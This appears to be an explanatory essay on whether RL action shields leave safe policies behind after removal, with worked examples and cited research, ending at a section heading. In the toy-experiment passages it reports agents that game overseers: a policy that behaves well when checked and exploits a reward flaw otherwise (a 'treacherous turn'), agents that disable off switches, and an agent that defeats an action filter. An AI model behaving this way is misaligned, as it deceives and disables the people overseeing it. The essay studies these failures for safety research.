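# Do action shields in reinforcement learning leave lasting safe dispositions?

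## What a shield does and what would count as a learned disposition

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Because the agent makes mistakes as it learns, engineers who train agents for vehicles, robots or industrial plant often put a safeguard between the agent and the world. An action shield is a safeguard that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe, during training, operation or both. It is separate from the rule the agent learns for choosing actions. Control engineers use a similar method, run time assurance (RTA), in which a monitor overrides unsafe commands while a system operates.

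A working shield keeps the agent's behavior safe while it is on, but this does not show whether the agent has learned to avoid the blocked actions, or whether it would keep avoiding them once the shield is off. These questions matter in practice because a shield for a large environment can require a lot of computation, and it gives no protection where its model of the environment is wrong.

### The learning problem

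Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and returns a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This objective accounts for safety only if a designer includes it in the reward.

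Many algorithms estimate values. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and continues from there, so it includes later consequences as well as the immediate reward. An agent with accurate values can act well by picking the action with the highest one. It can't reliably estimate the value of an action it never tries, so it has to explore, typically by acting at random now and then. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation, instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable.

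Algorithms also differ in whose conduct they evaluate. An on-policy method estimates the value of the policy that is actually acting, random exploration included. An off-policy method learns about one policy from data that another generated. Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, updates its estimates by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,],$$

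where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The maximum means that the update assumes the best possible next action, whatever the agent really does next. The on-policy method Sarsa puts the value of the action actually taken in place of the maximum.

The difference can determine how cautious an agent becomes. In a classroom problem called cliff walking, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and one move in ten is random. Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so a random move occasionally sends the agent over. With the same cliff and rewards, Sarsa learns a longer route further from the edge, because its estimates account for the falls that random moves cause. A shield complicates this further because the action the policy proposes can differ from the one the environment executes, and the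 learner may record either.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, work through the construction with a hot-water tank. The agent controls an inflow valve and must learn to run it in a way that saves energy, because nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The engineers do know that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and that between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. They also know the safety rule, which requires that the 100-litre tank neither overflow nor run dry, and that the valve keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

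Building a shield requires two inputs. The first is the safety rule, written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "the level is always below 100") and translated into an automaton that tracks whether the rule still holds. The second is an abstraction, a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. The abstraction can omit anything irrelevant to safety, such as energy use in the tank example.

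From these two the method builds a game between the agent and the environment, with 602 states for the tank. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any response that the model permits, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to solve such a game by working backwards. Start with the set of unsafe states. Add every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads into the set. Repeat until there is nothing left to add. The states still outside form the winning region $W$, from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. In game state $g$, after observation $l$, the shield permits the actions

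$$\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all actions and $\delta$ gives the next state of the game.

This lets the shield act before a violation becomes unavoidable. The tank's shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds and could admit six litres while nothing drains. It also holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is as permissive as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, nothing the agent did afterwards could rule out a violation.

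The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the real tank does something the abstraction excludes, the construction treats the game as won and moves to a state from which every continuation counts as safe. From then on the shield blocks no actions, and the environment executes whatever the policy proposes.

Worst-case reasoning is often too strict to be useful. A delivery drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough, so engineers also build probabilistic shields. These permit an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps would be at most some threshold $\varepsilon$, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. In an example from the review, the specification allows a risk of 0.1 over four steps, and a policy can satisfy it by taking a certain risky action at most once. The shield permits that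 action at every step, because acting carefully afterwards would still keep the risk within the limit. An agent that takes it every time violates the specification even with the shield on, so safety under a probabilistic shield depends partly on the policy.

### Masking, replacement and projection

In action masking (pre-shielding), the shield reads the state and removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses. The agent picks from the remaining actions, the environment executes the choice, and the learner updates on the result. Masked versions of proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Mathematically, this is the same as training in a decision process that lacks the unsafe actions. The action the agent proposes is always the one executed, and the agent gets no information about the forbidden actions, neither a bad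 outcome nor a penalty.

Action replacement, a form of post-shielding, checks each action after the agent proposes it. The shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones with a safe action, which is either fixed or the first safe entry in a ranking supplied by the agent. The environment then returns a reward for the executed action, and the designer must decide what reward the learner records for the proposed one. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first is an intervention penalty, which assigns a negative reward to the unsafe proposal so that the agent can learn it was unsafe without ever executing it. The second assigns the proposal the reward that its substitute earned. With this second option, an optimal policy may include unsafe proposals and, in their words, "the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions".

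They conclude that under either scheme the shield has to stay on after training, because even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. The review recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield chose, because otherwise the learner attributes the consequences to an action that didn't cause them.

Action projection suits continuous actions such as thrust or steering angle. Given a proposal $a$ in state $s$, the shield executes the nearest member of the safe set,

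$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a' - a \rVert .$$

If the safe limit is 5 metres a second and a drone proposes to fly towards a wall at 8, projection reduces its speed to 5, as it would if the drone had proposed 80. As with replacement, designers differ on what to record for training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) benchmarks four variants of projection, labelled naive, adaption penalty, safe action and both. Two agents with identical projection shields may therefore receive quite different training signals.

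Alshiekh and colleagues also show that learning algorithms which converge without a shield still converge with one, so long as the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule. Their argument treats the shield and environment as one larger environment, and the algorithm converges to the best policy for that combination. This doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe without the shield. Suppose the tank is nearly full and the policy proposes to open the valve. A replacement shield keeps the valve shut, so the proposal is harmless, but with the shield off the same proposal would open it. What the learner retains from such overridden proposals depends on the algorithm and on how the overrides are recorded.

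### Constrained optimisation

Blocking is only one way to make reinforcement learning safer. The review lists two others: shaping the reward so that it favours safe actions, and adding a second function that assigns a cost to unsafe ones. Constrained optimisation takes the cost-function route. It looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{t+1}\Big] \le d,$$

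where $c$ is the safety cost and $d$ the limit on it. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit, and lowers it when there is room to spare. A warehouse robot might incur a cost of 1 for each collision, with a limit of one collision in ten runs. Early in training it collides often, the weight climbs, and policies that collide become poor solutions to the training problem.

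Nothing blocks the robot's actions at any stage, so it carries out whatever it proposes and experiences the consequences. This means real collisions during training, and the limit holds only on average, so a particular run may still go badly. However, unlike a record achieved behind a shield, a good safety record at the end of training is direct evidence about the policy, at least for the situations that training covered. An intervention penalty falls somewhere between the two methods, since the shield still blocks the action while the penalty changes the objective.

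Constrained optimisation does not necessarily produce lasting dispositions, though. The cost term shaped the policy only in the states the agent visited during training. If someone later drops the term and resumes training, nothing in the new objective preserves the avoidance.

### The packed glass

Philosophers have long argued about how to tell what a thing would do from what it does. A disposition is a property of the "would" kind: a glass is fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest analysis holds that an object is disposed to break when struck just in case it would break if it were struck. Johnston and Bird each raised the case of a fragile glass in protective packing. Strike it and it survives, so by the simple analysis it is not fragile. Most people would say that it is, and that the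 packing merely interrupts the process that would otherwise lead from the blow to the breakage. (The philosophers' word for such packing is a "masker", which has nothing to do with action masking.)

Packing keeps a glass whole by changing only what happens to it, but annealing changes the glass itself. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis mentions that glass-blowers anneal a newly made joint to make it less fragile.

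A shield constrains an agent's actions from outside its policy. An agent behind a replacement shield would have a spotless safety record whether its policy avoided the dangerous action unprompted or proposed it at every opportunity and was overruled.

The comparison with packed glass fails on the question at issue. The glass was fragile before anyone packed it, but a policy trained behind a shield develops while the shield is active, so the shield may change the disposition it hides. An intervention penalty might make the policy itself somewhat safer. Masking might leave it with no settled tendency towards actions it has never tried.

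Choi and Gundersen reject the usual verdict on the glass. They hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, someone could say that a shielded agent is not disposed to act unsafely. The dispute matters little here, because both sides agree about what would happen to the glass once unpacked, and the definition of a learned disposition can include the corresponding condition. An agent's learned disposition is what its policy would do across a range of situations, including those in which nothing would stop it. Defined this way, it belongs to the policy alone, not to the policy and shield together. Lewis thought that two intrinsically identical objects must share their dispositions. Applying this idea to a glass requires an imaginary duplicate, but a policy's file can easily be copied and the copy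 run without the shield.

The definition covers a range of situations because dispositions come in degrees. Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to behave in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This fits policies well, since one that proposes an unsafe action in 1 per cent of dangerous states has a stronger disposition to act safely than one that does so in 30 per cent. The standard objection to the proposal, that nobody has a principled way of weighting the cases, also applies to policies. A tester who samples states from the agent's habitual route may get a very different percentage from one who starts the agent at the edge of the cliff.

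### Three tests

The most direct test is the removal test, in which the experimenter freezes the policy so that it stops learning, switches the shield off, and runs the policy in its training environment. If the policy becomes markedly less safe or less successful at its task, it depends on the shield.

If the agent still makes random exploratory moves during the test, some violations will come from those moves and not from the policy's preferred actions, as with the Q-learner on the cliff edge. Some shielded agents also take the shield's internal state as an input. For these agents, the experimenter should disable the blocking but keep that input running, or else the test removes information the agent was trained to use as well as the shield. The experiment also needs a comparison agent trained without a shield, since a weak algorithm may produce crashes in either case. A failure does not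 establish that the policy favours the unsafe action. The policy may be choosing more or less at random in states where training gave it no guidance, a difference that matters to whoever has to repair the training.

A test of further training switches the shield off and lets the agent keep learning. Its results are harder to interpret because the agent can change during the test. The philosopher Martin described a similar problem, imagining a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire conducts when touched, even though it was dead until the test began. Similarly, an agent may crash repeatedly in its first unshielded hour, learn from the crashes and drive perfectly by evening. An experimenter who measures only in the evening will credit the shield with what the agent learned from crashing. An agent can also start out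 safe, discover that a formerly blocked shortcut earns more reward, and begin to take it.

Lewis repaired the simple analysis by asking what the object would do if it kept the relevant intrinsic property throughout the test. Freezing the policy meets this condition, so a frozen test measures the disposition that training left behind. A test in which learning continues measures how stable that disposition is, and a policy can pass one test and fail the other. The learning test is informative only if the experimenter counts violations from the first unshielded step and compares them with those of an agent learning from scratch. If the reward penalises violations, the learning test shows how much of a head start the shield gave. If the reward ignores violations or favours the unsafe action, the test shows whether avoidance survives pressure against it.

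The remaining test puts the agent in new situations, such as a changed layout, an unfamiliar obstacle, or a hazard that the safety rule does not cover. A policy may have learned little more than which grid cells the shield guarded, or it may have learned something general about edges, and only a changed grid can distinguish the two. Here too, the policy can be frozen to test how far its avoidance generalises, or left to learn, which mixes generalisation with adaptation. The shield can also stay on. As the review points out, a shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. If the object is misclassified, the agent's behaviour depends on its policy even while the shield is running.

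### Counting interventions

Researchers can look for learning without removing the shield by counting how often it intervenes. If the count falls during training, the policy must be proposing fewer unsafe actions, which suggests learning. A count that stays high late in training is good evidence that the policy still proposes actions the shield forbids, but a low count is much weaker evidence of a safe disposition.

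One reason is that the count covers only the states the agent visits, and the shield helps determine which states it visits. *On Dispositional Masks* makes a similar point about a glass in bubble wrap that nobody ever drops. The glass's fragility is masked the whole time, but what actually happens to the glass isn't enough by itself to show this. An agent whose route under the shield never passes a cliff will record no interventions at cliffs, whatever it would do beside one. The count also leaves out unsafe acts that the specification omits.

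The count can mislead in the other direction too, because some interventions block actions that would not have caused an accident. The tank's shield blocks the valve at 94 litres on the worst-case assumption that nothing will drain for three seconds, though usually something would. With projection, the count treats a 1 per cent correction the same as a full reversal of the steering, so it is better to report the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

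The count is meaningless for a masked agent, which never proposes an unsafe action because it is never offered one. The nearest substitute is the probability the policy would give to the forbidden actions if the mask were lifted. Computing this amounts to running a removal test one state at a time.

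## Theory: what value-learning agents retain from overridden actions

The main theoretical result about overridden agents came from research on off switches. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it carries a larger reward. But half the time it rains while the robot is outside, and a human has to shut it down and bring it indoors, so it gets no reward for the trip. In the robot's data, going outside yields less reward than the designers intended, so it may learn to stay in and sort. The interventions were only meant to keep the robot dry, but they have changed the task it is learning.

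Throwing away the data from interrupted trips is likely to introduce another bias. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. While it lasts, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, and the learner records the resulting actions as if the agent had chosen them. One of their examples is effectively an action-replacement shield. When a robot is on the verge of a cliff, a detector triggers the interruption, and the interruption policy moves the robot away from the edge.

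Let $\pi$ be the agent's own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the interruption policy, and $I(s)$ the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption. The agent then acts according to

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + (1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The factor $\theta_t$ caps the probability of an interruption. It starts below 1 and approaches 1 as training goes on. Whether the result applies to shields depends on this cap.

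A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, however it is interrupted, its own policy $\pi$ tends towards the policy that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together, and describes safely interruptible agents as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. A policy of this kind, frozen after enough training, should do as well with its shield switched off as a policy that never had a shield.

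Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay where it is, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, always taking the reward of 1 has a value of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and staying put has a value of 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first plan is worth at most 1.75, so staying put is better. Sarsa learns from what happens, interruptions included, so it learns to stay put, and its policy is still to stay put when the interruptions end.

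A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the update uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa.

### The modified-action decision process

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to almost any kind of override. They take an ordinary Markov decision process with reward function $R$ and add one component, the probability $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that the environment executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

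The model separates two policies that are identical in ordinary reinforcement learning. Proposed actions follow $\pi$, which Langlois and Everitt call the virtual policy. Executed actions follow

$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which they call the empirical policy. Without a shield, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$ and the two coincide. An action mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others until they sum to 1. A replacement shield moves the probability of the forbidden actions onto their substitute. $P_A$ can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who inspects a policy's internal workings before letting it proceed, as well as accidents such as a damaged motor.

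There are several standard ways to define the best policy in a decision process, and without overrides they all agree. With overrides they can disagree, and an algorithm's response to a shield depends on which definition it implements. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The equation does not contain the override rule $P_A$. The first term is the reward for executing $a$, the expectation is over the states that follow when $a$ is executed, and the maximum is over all actions, including those a shield would block. The solution is therefore the values of the best unshielded policy, with or without the shield.

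An override changes how often the learner sees an action, but not what the action does when it runs. Suppose a delivery robot proposes the main road every morning and a supervisor diverts it down a side street nine times out of ten. When the robot does take the main road, the trip takes as long as it would have without the supervisor. If the robot records each journey time under the road it actually used, it eventually learns the right time for both roads, and the diversions only slow the learning down.

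Sarsa can be generalised in two ways, because its update needs a next action and the process now has two candidates. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would propose:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Empirical Sarsa uses the action the environment executes:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

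As exploration fades, Virtual Sarsa's policy always picks the action with the highest value, so its average becomes Q-learning's maximum and both algorithms reach the same answer. Langlois and Everitt recount that Leike and colleagues had found that Sarsa adapts to modified actions while Q-learning ignores them, and suspected that the cause was the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa overturned that explanation because it is on-policy and ignores modified actions too. Whether an algorithm adapts to them depends on which next action its update assumes.

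Empirical Sarsa adapts only partly to overrides. Its values correctly account for overrides at later steps, but it chooses the current action with the highest value as though that action were certain to be executed. It therefore avoids states where later overrides would reduce its reward, but it doesn't adjust its current proposal to get around an override. In some decision processes, its equations have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct one in which the override applies only if the policy chooses a particular action with probability 1. That action has the highest value unless the policy always chooses it, so no policy can satisfy the equations.

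The last objective ignores the structure of the problem and looks for the policy with the highest total reward, given whatever the overrides do:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \pi, P_A\Big].$$

Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and favour those that score well. They treat a shield as part of the environment, so they will favour policies whose proposed actions earn more by getting around it. Langlois and Everitt cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned action filter.

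In the cliff-walking problem, Sarsa took a longer route because random moves near the edge sometimes ended in a fall. A shield that blocks every fall removes the reason for the detour, so empirical Sarsa would learn the short route along the edge. If the agent still made some random moves after the shield was turned off, it would sometimes fall.

### The toy experiments

Langlois and Everitt trained all four algorithms in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw always yields more reward. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which loses it a lot of reward.

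Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to choose reality over the simulation and to exploit the reward flaw in both. The supervisor caught them almost every time and they earned very little, but their policies never adapted. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without interference. The evolution strategy found the highest-reward policy, which completes the task as intended in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well while someone is checking in order to misbehave later. They consider the Q-learner arguably preferable despite its low reward, since its behavior makes the reward flaw obvious to the supervisor.

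All four policies exploit the flaw when they act in reality, so none of the algorithms would have had a learned tendency to hold back if Langlois and Everitt had removed the supervisor at the end. For Q-learning, this follows from the theorem, because its policy converges to whatever is best without overrides, and the reward in this environment favours the action the supervisor was there to prevent. An algorithm that ignores the shield learns a safe policy only if the reward itself makes the unsafe action a bad choice.

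The other two environments came from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful changes. A designer can get both cases right by recording the whisky's effect as part of the environment, which means logging the action the agent proposed instead of the one that ran. The same choice arises with shields, but the results are worse.

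The supervisor in the first environment was also unreliable. The Q-learner kept exploring among three actions at a rate of 0.1, so in about 7 per cent of the supervisor's checks it did something other than exploit. The supervisor then let it act in reality, where it could learn the reward for exploiting. The experiment agrees with the theorem partly because the supervisor did not always override the agent.

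Langlois and Everitt also use causal diagrams to work out whether an algorithm has an incentive to defeat overrides. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) question this kind of analysis and list Langlois and Everitt's work among its applications. They show that one diagram can fit two systems with different incentives, and they trust the method only when the mechanisms behind the non-decision variables don't depend on other mechanisms in the model. This objection doesn't affect the convergence theorems, whose proofs don't use the diagrams.

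Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The process of training a policy usually meets this definition, but the frozen policy it produces usually doesn't. Switching off a shield changes the effects of the actions a policy proposes, but a frozen policy keeps proposing the same ones. Its behavior without the shield therefore depends on what it had learned by the time training stopped.

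### The action that never runs

Q-learning's values provably converge if the learner experiences every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt point out that this condition refers to executed actions. Random exploration affects only what the agent proposes, so it doesn't guarantee that the environment executes every action.

A perfect shield violates the condition by design. It never lets a dangerous action run, so the learner never observes the consequences and never updates the action's value from experience. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the actions the shield blocks.

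Orseau and Armstrong recognised the difficulty, which is why their definition includes the cap $\theta_t$. Interrupting with probability 1 in particular situations, they note, can prevent the agent from reaching the optimal policy. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, on the $n$-th visit to a state the agent explores with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ and an interruption fails with probability at least $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants no greater than 1. With $m$ actions available, the chance that the environment executes any given action on that visit is at least

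$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}.$$

The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so every action runs infinitely often, if ever more rarely.

At a cliff, this means the agent must keep falling off. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, an agent that reaches the edge a million times will step off at least seven times on average. Getting wet seven times would be acceptable for a robot learning the value of outdoor work, but the shield is supposed to prevent falls that wreck the robot. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a fall it can't recover from. A simulator can meet this assumption by restarting the agent, but simulated falls do little harm, so there is less reason to use a perfect shield there.

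Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of safe interruptibility for a more powerful, idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. This proof also requires infinitely many stretches of exploration without an interruption.

The theorem covers overrides that sometimes fail, such as those by a human overseer who reacts too late. A probabilistic shield is an intermediate case because the agent may have a few accidents and learn from them, but it never executes actions above the risk threshold, so it doesn't learn their values.

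*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a wrapper that gives the agent an action mask at every training step, so that unsafe actions never run. In one demonstration, the agent has to reach a goal without letting an adversary catch it. The shield means the agent is "freed to focus on learning the task" and needn't discover how to evade the adversary by trial and error. This helps while the shield is on, but the agent has had no occasion to learn evasion for itself. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lack of data about blocked actions also affects the shield. The shield estimates risk from a Q-learning agent's own data, so training has to gather some data beyond the actions the shield currently allows, which creates a trade-off between safety and exploration.

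Another option is to credit the outcome to the proposed action. The agent then gets an outcome to learn from each time it proposes stepping off the cliff, but that outcome comes from the substitute action. Alshiekh and colleagues showed that the algorithm then converges to the best policy for the shielded world. The values it learns for dangerous proposals therefore apply only while the shield is in place. Crediting the executed action instead gives the learner the right target but no evidence about the dangerous action.

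### A cliff edge in numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the agent retains under each choice. An agent at a cliff edge takes one action, and then the episode ends. Stepping off gives a reward of −100 and turning back gives +1. A perfect replacement shield changes every attempt to step off into turning back. After long training, someone freezes the policy and removes the shield.

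The outcome depends partly on how the policy turns values into choices. A greedy policy takes the action with the higher value. A softmax policy at temperature 1 chooses in proportion to the exponential of each value, so that

$$P(\text{step off}) = \frac{e^{Q(\text{off})}}{e^{Q(\text{off})} + e^{Q(\text{back})}}.$$

The table gives the softmax results.

| What the learner recorded | Value of stepping off | Value of turning back | Chance of stepping off | Average reward without the shield |
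|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action, starting guess of 0 | 0 | 1 | 27% | −26.2 |
| Proposed action | 1 | 1 | 50% | −49.5 |
| Proposed action, intervention penalty of 2 | −1 | 1 | 12% | −11.0 |
| Real falls, with no shield | −100 | 1 | practically 0 | +1.0 |

When the learner credits the executed action, the value of stepping off stays at its initial estimate. If that estimate is 0, a greedy policy turns back and would pass a removal test, although it has learned nothing about the fall. If the estimate is 5, the greedy policy proposes to step off on every visit. The shield overrides it, the learner records another +1 for turning back, and the 5 never changes. Programmers sometimes choose high initial values to encourage an agent to try every action once. Both agents could train on identical recorded experience, yet only the one that started at 5 would step off the edge once the shield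 is removed.

When the learner credits the proposed action, it learns the same value for both proposals, because under the shield both lead to turning back and a reward of 1. A softmax policy therefore chooses each proposal half the time at any temperature, and averages $0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 1 = -49.5$ once the shield is removed. A greedy policy's choice depends on the tie-breaking rule.

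With an intervention penalty of 2, the agent values turning back above stepping off. A greedy policy would now turn back every time, where before its choice depended on a starting guess or a tie-break. The softmax policy still steps off about 12 per cent of the time, because its choices depend on the size of the gap between the values. It has learned that stepping off is 2 points worse than turning back, whereas the true difference is 101. In general, a penalty of $p$ gives a $1/(1+e^p)$ chance of stepping off, so getting below one in a thousand takes a penalty of about 7. A much larger penalty would do no harm in this example, but real shields also block some harmless actions, and a heavy penalty for those can drive the agent away from useful behaviour near the boundary. Researchers have measured the effect of penalties in games, grid worlds and continuous control.

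A learner that has actually fallen many times steps off less than once in $10^{43}$ choices, but even one fall makes it careful. If the starting value is 0 and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome, a single fall lowers the value of stepping off to −10. With turning back valued at 1, the softmax policy then steps off about once in 60,000 choices. One real fall therefore makes stepping off far less likely than any number of interventions at a penalty of 2 would. Because Q-learning is off-policy, the agent could also learn from a fall in a simulator or in another robot's log, provided that the conditions there resemble the real cliff closely enough.

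### What designers record in practice

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four ways to record an overridden action. The learner can store the proposed action with the reward for the executed one, which the survey calls naive. It can add a penalty to that record, or store the executed action with its own reward. It can also store two records, one for the penalised proposal and one for the executed action. At the cliff edge, this last method produces the same values as the penalty alone, but the learner more quickly learns the value of turning back.

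The survey lists 17 general-purpose methods that replace or project actions. Six add a penalty, five use the naive record and two store the executed action. The remaining four use a special algorithm, apply the shield only after training, or have no recording method listed. Published methods therefore differ in what they record, which determines which row of the table applies to an agent. The survey suggests they differ because on-policy algorithms are designed for data from their own policy, which favours recording the proposed action, while off-policy algorithms can accept an executed action that the policy never chose.

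The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of the learner that estimates values, learn from the action the environment executed and not only from the unsafe proposal. The *Communications of the ACM* review makes a similar recommendation. This is sound advice if the shield stays on, but it leaves the learner with no evidence about the value of the blocked action, which is a problem if the shield will be removed.

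Projection causes the same problems with continuous actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) show that a critic trained only on executed actions learns nothing meaningful outside the safe set. They also prove that, if the critic is trained on proposals, every unsafe proposal has the same value as the safe action that replaces it, and they call this a "flat-lining critic". If projection limits the drone to 5 metres a second near a wall, an accurate critic trained this way rates proposals of 8 and 80 equally. An inaccurate critic may happen to rate the slower proposal higher, but nothing ensures that it will.

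The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of $w$ and a limit of 5, the penalty is $9w$ for proposing 8 and $5625w$ for proposing 80, so the learner can distinguish them. But the penalty measures how much the shield corrected the action, which may have little relation to how bad the accident would have been. If the limit were also 5 near a hedge, proposing to fly at the hedge at 8 would incur the same penalty as proposing to fly at the wall at 8.

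### Beyond the edge itself

When a task involves more than one decision, a wrong value for a blocked action can spread to other states, because Q-learning estimates each action partly from the best value available in the next state. Suppose the agent in the example is now one step back from the edge, the discount factor is 0.9, and walking to the edge earns no reward. If the learner credits executed actions and started with a guess of 5 for stepping off, it will value walking to the edge at $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The correct value is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, since the best action at the edge is to turn back. The untested guess therefore draws the agent toward the edge from a distance. The shield blocks the step off the edge every time, so the agent never gets the experience that would correct the guess.

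Masked versions of deep Q-learning avoid this by taking the maximum over permitted actions only, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains. In the example, this restores the correct value of 0.9. If the mask blocks only actions that the best unshielded policy would avoid anyway, restricting the maximum does not change the target, and the learner can learn correct values for every permitted action. It would still have no basis for ranking the forbidden actions, so a greedy policy that gains access to them could choose badly even in states where its values for the permitted actions are correct. If the mask blocks something the reward favours, such as a dangerous shortcut, even the values of permitted actions will be correct only while the shortcut stays blocked.

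The calculations above assume that each value is stored as a separate entry in a table. Most modern agents use neural networks, in which updating one value also shifts others. The estimated value of stepping off a particular cliff therefore changes from its starting guess even if the agent never falls from it. The estimate may drop to a sensible level if the agent has had accidents at similar edges that the shield didn't cover, or it may rise along with the values of safe actions nearby. The convergence theorems can't be used to predict which will happen, because they apply only to learners that store every value separately.

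## Theory: what policy-gradient agents retain from masked and projected actions

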